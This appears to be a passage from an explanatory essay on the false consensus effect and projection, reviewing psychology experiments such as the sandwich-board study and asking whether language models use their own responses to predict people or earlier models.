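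| Study | What the forecast is about | What the outsider has to go on | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often a model does something in different situations | The same test items, with no record of the model | Almost none |
| Mayne and colleagues | The model's decision in a similar case, from an explanation | The original case and the model's answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
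| *Would this change your answer?* | The effect of many kinds of change to a prompt | About 24,000 examples of the model's behaviour | None found |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing a planted hint | Training on the model's behaviour | Yes |

Most of these results are compatible. An outsider who has seen one diagnosis has much less information than one who has trained on 24,000 examples, so a model could have a small advantage over the first and none over the second. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations, and a model might be able to explain a decision it has just made without knowing how often it makes such decisions.

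The results with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B are harder to reconcile, because the models and the basic test were the same. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had found none on a similar task with other models. Alternatively, a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can use any private information, which would take more examples when the questions are more varied. Researchers could test the second idea by training both models on more and more of the varied questions. If the idea is right, the model should eventually outperform the outsider.

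## When are your own responses a guide to what others will do?

An agent that has worked out its own response can also use it to guess someone else's. If the woman in bed finds that she would stay there, she may expect her sister to stay in bed too. In 1931, Katz and Allport reported that the more cheating students admitted to, the more they expected of others. Early researchers mostly thought this kind of projection was irrational, but some later ones have argued that a reasonable person would do it too.

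### The sandwich board

*The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) describes the best-known experiment on projection. The researchers asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board and count the people who commented on it. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of the students and "Repent" for the other half. Students could refuse and still get credit for taking part. They marked their decisions privately and then estimated how many others would agree.

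| Sign | Students who agreed to wear it | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Repent | 50% | 64% | 23% |

For both signs, the students who agreed expected more people to agree than the students who refused did. Ross and colleagues called this the false consensus effect.

In the false consensus effect, people who make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. Despite the name, this doesn't mean that both groups overestimate how many others are like them. The students who agreed to wear "Eat at Joe's" thought their choice was less popular than it was. Ross and colleagues expect a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers to know that few people would join him, but to find it less odd than the rest of us do.

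People also project choices they have only imagined. Another 104 students read about the sandwich board and said what they would do. Those who said they would wear it expected 61% of their peers to agree, and those who said they wouldn't expected 30%. (About half of these students said they would wear each sign, which was accurate for "Repent" but too low for "Eat at Joe's".)

In a questionnaire about students' habits and opinions, students who chose an answer thought it was more common than students who chose the alternative did, on 32 of 34 questions. Students who preferred brown bread estimated that 53% of students did, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37% preferred brown. The differences were small and unreliable for everyday activities such as playing tennis, perhaps because students can see how often their friends play.

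Projection also affected how the students judged character. Ross and colleagues showed them answers from two supposed participants, one who had agreed to wear the sign and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the personality of the one who had agreed. Students who had agreed found both choices about equally revealing. So someone who imagines the trolley problem could also make the opposite of the mistake discussed earlier. She could assume that most people share her unusual response and miss something distinctive about herself.

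### Your own choice as a sample of one

The two groups of students gave different estimates of the same number, so at least one group must have been wrong. Ross and colleagues saw this as a bias, but people can reason well and still reach different estimates if they have different evidence. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) illustrates this with a woman who draws a blue chip from an urn of unknown contents while her fiancé draws nothing. She should expect more blue chips in the urn than he does.

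The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a person's own choice is evidence about what others will do, just as anyone else's choice is. Dawes (1999) explained this in terms of correlation. Any given person is more likely to do something if it is common, so learning that one person does it is evidence that it is common. He pointed out that psychologists had called this inference a false consensus effect when the one person was oneself.

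To see how much one choice should count, let *p* be the proportion of students who would wear the sign, and suppose that a student begins by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her best estimate is then 1/2. If she finds that she would wear it herself, high values of *p* become more likely, because a student picked at random from such a population would probably agree. Weighting each value by the chance of one agreement gives a new estimate of

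∫ *p* × *p* d*p* / ∫ *p* d*p* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. A student who would refuse should estimate 1/3 by the same reasoning. More generally, someone who knows of *n* people, *k* of whom agree, should estimate

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

So two students who made different choices and know nothing else should give estimates 33 percentage points apart. In the experiment with real sandwich boards, the two groups' estimates averaged 62% and 33% across the two signs, a difference of 29 points. The students therefore gave their own choices about the right weight for people who knew nothing else. But Stanford students presumably knew something about how their peers react to embarrassing requests, and that should have brought their estimates closer together.

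One's own choice matters less as other evidence accumulates. If three of nine other students agree to wear the sign, the formula gives 4/11, or 36%. A student who would also agree can count herself, making four out of ten, which raises the estimate to 5/12, or 42%. If she would refuse, the estimate falls to 4/12, or 33%. The difference is now only 8 points, and with *n* other people it is 1/(*n* + 3). Someone who knew the answers of all 70,000 people in the survey by Awad and colleagues could ignore her own view of the trolley problem when estimating how many visitors to that website would share it.

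These calculations assume that she knows what she would do. If she has only imagined it, she should allow for being wrong. Suppose her predictions about herself are right 80% of the time, whichever choice she predicts. If she predicts that she would wear the sign, her estimate should be 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3, or 60%, instead of 67%.

Your imagined response is even weaker evidence of what others will do if everyone's imagination goes wrong in the same direction. Most of the women who imagined the job interview with offensive questions expected to refuse to answer at least one, but none of the women who faced the questions refused. The imagined refusals were good evidence of what other women would predict, but very poor evidence of what those women would do.

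Dawes's argument also requires some connection between the predictor and the people she is predicting. In Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, the connection is that everyone comes from the same population, but nobody knows what that population is like. Suppose 80% of people are inclined to share money in one possible population, and 20% in another, and both are equally likely. A woman who is inclined to share can be 80% confident that she belongs to the first population. The chance that the next person is also inclined to share is therefore

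0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If half of the people in each population were inclined to share, she would learn nothing from her own inclination, and this figure would be 0.5.

Vanberg also works out what someone inclined to share should think others expect of her. She should think that 68% of people have the same inclination, and that they will give a 68% chance that she shares. The other 32% will give a 32% chance. On average, she should think that others give a chance of 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32, or about 56%. This matters to economists because people who treat others generously often believe that others expect it of them. Vanberg shows that this correlation would appear even if their beliefs had no influence on their behaviour, so it isn't enough to show that they are generous because they don't want to disappoint anyone.

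A person's own experience can also be an unrepresentative sample. Pelham suggests that people who live in a cold place may conclude that it is cold elsewhere too, and doubt that the world is warming. Local weather is some evidence about the weather elsewhere, but it is much better evidence about the next town than about another continent.

### How much weight people give themselves

Most people gain some accuracy by assuming that others agree with them, because most people are in the majority on most questions. If 70% of film-goers like an actor and each film-goer assumes that the majority shares her opinion of him, 70% of them are right. Krueger and Clement imagine four actors, two liked by 70% of film-goers and two liked by 30%. If people's opinions of each actor were independent of their opinions of the others, only 24% of people would share the majority's opinion of all four. But someone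 who doesn't know which of her opinions are unusual does best to treat each as probably typical.

Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, found that many people rely too little on their own attitudes when predicting those of others. He asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. Overall, 65% would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight. Among those predicting consumers, 63% gave their own attitudes too much weight, but only 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting spouses did.

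In some cases, people overestimated how much others agreed with them but would still have made better predictions by projecting more. They had other information about the people they were predicting, but had trouble picking out what was relevant and using it consistently. For example, a graduate student might predict other graduate students' opinions by adjusting her own to fit a poor stereotype of them. Her prediction may then be less accurate than if she had just given her own opinion. The right amount of projection therefore depends partly on what people would use in its place.

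Krueger and Clement tested whether people give their own answer more weight than someone else's. They asked 97 students at Brown University whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and how many people would agree. The students also saw how one other person, supposedly chosen at random, had answered. The table shows their final estimates beside those from Dawes's formula for a sample of two.

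| Student's own answer | The other person's answer | Average estimate of how many agree | Estimate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 71% | 75% |
| Agree | Disagree | 59% | 50% |
| Disagree | Agree | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | Disagree | 40% | 25% |

When a student and the other person gave different answers, it shouldn't have mattered which answer was the student's, yet the estimates differed by 12 points. Overall, a student's own answer shifted the estimate by about 21 points, and the other person's answer shifted it by less than 10. The students also expected the other person to project, predicting that someone who agreed would estimate 66% and someone who disagreed would estimate 48%. So they understood that people's opinions affect their estimates, but didn't correct their own estimates for this.

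In another experiment, Krueger and Clement asked 222 students how many people at Stanford had agreed to wear the sandwich board. They then told the students to suppose they had met one participant who agreed, then three, then twenty. By the formula, estimates after twenty agreements should be above 90%, and the student's own preference should change them by 4 points. Students who would have worn the sign estimated 67% on average, while those who wouldn't estimated 52%, a difference of 15 points.

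People give a sample of one less weight when it has nothing to do with them. A further 97 students estimated the proportion of blue chips in an urn before and after imagining that they had drawn a blue one. The right answer after one chip is 67%, but three quarters of the students stayed at 50%. If people ignore a chip but rely heavily on their own choice, understanding Dawes's argument is probably not why they project. When they have no other information, giving too much weight to their own choice happens to make up for giving too little to small samples.

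Krueger and Clement also tried to correct the bias, in a study that asked 122 students about 40 statements such as "I like poetry". They warned some students about the false consensus effect and showed some the true percentage after each estimate. Neither reliably reduced the bias, even when students had both. The students' estimates were only slightly related to the true percentages, and that relationship disappeared when the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers. So the little they got right about which statements were more popular came from projecting their own answers onto others.

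People with unusual opinions should project less than people with typical ones, but in this experiment they projected just as much. Vanberg thinks projecting just as much would be reasonable in a new situation. Someone who tries an unfamiliar food can start by assuming that others will react as she did, even if her tastes have been unusual before. That assumption is harder to defend after she has repeatedly seen how others differ from her.

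These students earned nothing for being accurate, and they may not have believed the strangers were real. Engelmann and Strobel (2000), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, paid people for accurate estimates and told them about choices that others in the room had made. In each session, 16 people chose between two options. Each person then saw the choices of four others and predicted those of the remaining eleven, according to *Opinions on the Tax Deductibility of Mortgages*. People still used their own choices to make predictions, but gave them too little weight.

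In *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly*, Engelmann and Strobel (2012) found that the bias came back when finding out what others had chosen took a small effort, which most people apparently didn't make. A 2004 version of the paper attributes the bias to poor information processing rather than egocentrism. On this view, people overweight their own choice mostly because they already know it, whereas they have to look for anyone else's. This can't fully explain Krueger and Clement's results, since their students had the other person's answer in front of them. Payment may have made the difference, or the other people's presence in the same room.

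People may also think they disagree about a question when they have understood it differently. Suppose two people are asked about "modern art", and one thinks of Matisse while the other thinks of a shark in a tank. If each assumes that everyone else is picturing the same thing they are, both can reasonably expect most people to share their reaction. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* describes experiments in which the effect was larger for general questions, which leave more room for interpretation, than for specific ones. People who chose differently also tended to interpret the options differently. The error is in the situation each person imagines, and they could correct it by asking what the other person thinks the question means.

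### Thirst, mugs and songs

When someone else is in a different situation, a person can't just assume he will respond as she does now. She has to imagine his situation, and her own state can distort what she imagines.

Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a university gym about hikers lost in the woods without food or water, some before they exercised and others afterwards. People who had just exercised, and were presumably thirstier, were more likely to say that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger, and to say the same of themselves if they were lost. Everyone was asked about the same hikers, so the difference must have come from the people at the gym. They seem to have imagined themselves in the woods, and their current thirst seems to have affected what they imagined.

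The students in the mug experiment misjudged how much they would want to keep a mug once they owned it. Van Boven, David Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) found that people make a similar mistake about each other. Owners overestimated what buyers would pay for a mug, and buyers underestimated what owners would charge. In further experiments, these errors cost people money in negotiations. The researchers traced the errors partly to people misjudging what they themselves would do in the other role. A buyer who thinks she would sell her own mug for $4 will probably offer an owner about $4 and be surprised when he refuses.

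It is even harder to leave out something you know. In her 1990 doctoral research, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and guess whether a listener would recognise them. The tappers expected listeners to identify about half, but the listeners identified only three of 120. A tapper hears the melody in her head, so the rhythm sounds obvious to her. To predict the listener's response, she would have to hear the taps without the melody, but she keeps hearing it even though she knows the listener can't.

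In all three cases, the predictor might have been right if the other person had been in the predictor's position. The thirsty person at the gym would be a good guide to someone on the next treadmill. She imagines the hikers' situation *s* incorrectly, but she may be right that hikers react to thirst as she does. She could reduce the error by having a drink before she answers, and the person tapping the song could ask somebody else to listen.

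Feelings can cause the same problem even when the predictor knows about them. In *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) studied people's predictions of how others would react to the prospect of embarrassment. They propose that someone predicting another person's response to an emotional situation first estimates what she would do herself, then adjusts for differences between them. If she underestimates her own fear, she adjusts from the wrong starting point, so she could know exactly how much shyer he is and still expect him to act more bravely than he will.

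### Starting from oneself and stopping too soon

Psychologists call the general pattern anchoring and adjustment. A person starts from a convenient value, adjusts it in the right direction, and tends to stop too early. Nicholas Epley, Boaz Keysar and two colleagues argued in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004) that people understand others this way, with their own view as the anchor.

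If this is right, people should take longer to reach an answer that differs from their own, and Epley and colleagues found that they did. People's estimates were also closer to their own view when they had to hurry, and further from it when they could earn money for being accurate. They seemed to stop adjusting once they reached a merely plausible answer. Someone in a hurry stops before that point, while someone with money at stake may continue past it.

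A simple formula shows why this causes more trouble with some people than with others. Let *x* be the predictor's own response, *y* the other person's, and *a* the fraction of the difference that she adjusts for. Her forecast is

*x* + *a*(*y* − *x*),

and it will be wrong by (1 − *a*)(*x* − *y*). If she always covers two thirds of the difference, her error is a third of it. On a scale from 0 to 100, she will be wrong by 2 points about a sister who differs from her by 6, and by 20 points about a stranger who differs by 60. She probably also knows less about the stranger, so she may cover a smaller fraction of a larger difference.

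This formula fits Epley and Dunning's charity sale fairly well. Students' forecasts about buying a daffodil were 40 points too high for themselves and 13 points too high for their peers. If they predicted their peers by starting from their forecasts for themselves, they made 27 points of the 40-point correction needed, or about two thirds. The fraction was also about two thirds for donations, and almost nine tenths for the cooperation game. The students may not have started from themselves, since general knowledge about how people treat charities could have produced the same estimates. But the figures show how someone could project onto others and still predict them better than she predicts herself, if she starts with a flattering forecast of her own behaviour and corrects it only when the question is about somebody else.

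Hoch's results also fit the formula. Graduate students differ more from the average married consumer than from each other, and far more of them projected too much when they predicted consumers than when they predicted other graduate students.

Knowing someone's choice doesn't tell you how strongly he feels about it. In Orhun and Urminsky's *Conditional Projection*, a woman with her own view of the 2008 American presidential candidates talks to a colleague she knows supports McCain. She can be sure that he prefers McCain to Obama, but he might think quite badly of Obama or even rather like him. She has no obvious way to tell which from his vote, so her own feelings could easily influence her guess.

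Adjusting more for the differences between yourself and another person doesn't always improve your prediction. A woman who has heard that engineers are unemotional might adjust too far when she predicts how her engineer brother will react. And if he makes decisions differently from her, she would do better to remember what he did last time than to imagine his circumstances more carefully.

### Models predicting people

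Unlike the sandwich-board students, a language model predicting people doesn't belong to the group it is making estimates about. Its responses might resemble people's because it learned from their writing to imitate them, or differ because its developers then trained it to behave as a careful assistant. Either way, it has read so much about how people behave that its own response should add little to a forecast. So if models do project onto people, their projection is harder to justify than the students' was.

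*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares language models' answers about what is right, what they expect people to do and what they would do themselves. In each scenario, someone witnesses a burglary, a fraud or an assault, which can be anything from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in hospital. The offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" With different wordings, this made 1,296 prompts, and they ran each one three times.

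All six models typically judged reporting to be right more than 90% of the time. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was a friend or relative. The models' own decisions were closer to their judgments of what was right than to their predictions about people. In one scenario, a witness's best friend breaks into a house to steal valuables. The model o3-mini judged that reporting him was right because the crime was serious, but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing so.

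These models expected people to report at a clearly different rate from the one they gave for themselves, so they weren't simply projecting. They seem to have used a general theory of how loyalty affects people, and the researchers note that people are less likely to report those close to them. But the study doesn't establish whether the models' forecasts were accurate, because it has no record of what witnesses to these crimes did.

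It is also unclear what a model means when it says it would report a friend. A chatbot has no best friend who could break into a house, so it may only be saying that reporting the friend is right. Models made similar statements when Blandfort and Pawar asked whether they would misuse a tool. The model asked about a friend may not have made a prediction about itself that it could project onto others.

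A gap between the averages doesn't rule out a false consensus effect either. A model can predict that most people would choose differently, while its own choice still raises its estimate of how many would choose the same. Detecting this would require comparing models that make different choices in the same scenario, to see whether those that would report the friend give higher estimates of how many people would report him. Comparing different scenarios wouldn't be enough, since a more serious crime is a good reason to expect more reporting from everyone.

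Junhyuk Choi, Yeseon Hong and Bugeun Kim tested for the effect directly in *People Will Agree What I Think* (2025). They concluded that several popular models predict that others will share their choices, and that the strength of the effect depends on the prompt's wording. Part of this could come from the training text. A model trained on many examples of people assuming that others agree with them could learn to write the same way, without using its own choice as evidence.

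Models can also overestimate how rational people are. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) compared models' predictions with a large collection of human choices between gambles. A perfectly consistent gambler might choose whichever option has the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability). A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, so she would prefer it to a certain $45. Many people would take the $45. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and the other models in the study predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they did.

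This might be projection, if the models would choose by expected value themselves. It might also be a theory they learned from people, who tend to assume others are rational when interpreting their choices. Liu and colleagues found that models and people drew very similar conclusions from someone's decisions. The models are now two years old, and newer ones may predict gamblers better. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could finetune a model to take more risks, without showing it any human choices, and test whether it then also expects people to take more risks.

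### Models predicting other models

Projection makes more sense when one model predicts another, particularly its predecessor. Binder suggests this kind of projection when he says a model could use its own default behaviour to predict its predecessor's text.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Naphade and colleagues used to score forecasts, also measures how well this would work. Suppose the older model continues "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" 60% of the time and "Etna" 40% of the time, and the new model would say "Fuji" 70% of the time and "Etna" 30%. If the new model uses its own habits as its forecast, the cost of the difference is

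0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.02.

A model that said "Fuji" only 10% of the time would have a cost of 0.75. A close successor could therefore predict its predecessor quite well without learning anything about it.

Projecting its own habits onto a writer would help a model most at the start of a text. After a few paragraphs, the model can usually tell a lot about the writer from the text itself and no longer needs to rely on its own habits. It would also have to recognise that the writer was a model like itself, because its habits could be a poor guide to what a Victorian novelist would write. Developers usually train a model on large amounts of text before they train it to behave as an assistant, so it may not yet have the habits it would need to project while reading most of that text.

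A researcher could test Binder's idea by having a finished model predict new text from its predecessor and from an unrelated model, matched for topic and difficulty. If it predicted its predecessor better, that would be some evidence for the idea, but the model might only have seen more of its predecessor's writing. The researcher could then finetune the model to have a new habit, such as preferring "Etna", and check whether its predictions of the predecessor shifted in the same direction. A shift would suggest that the model was using its own behaviour as a guide. The shift would also make the predictions less accurate, since the predecessor wouldn't have changed.

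For broader kinds of behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar's results give models a good reason to expect others to behave as they do. Other models' average behaviour predicted any given model's fairly well, and since correlation works in both directions, as Dawes pointed out, a model's actual behaviour should also help predict that of other models. But the model first has to know how it behaves, and these models mostly didn't. A model with a tool like the one in Christian and Mazor's experiments could put a copy of itself in the situation several times and see what it did. It could then treat the result as evidence about one model, and give it less weight as it learned how others had behaved.
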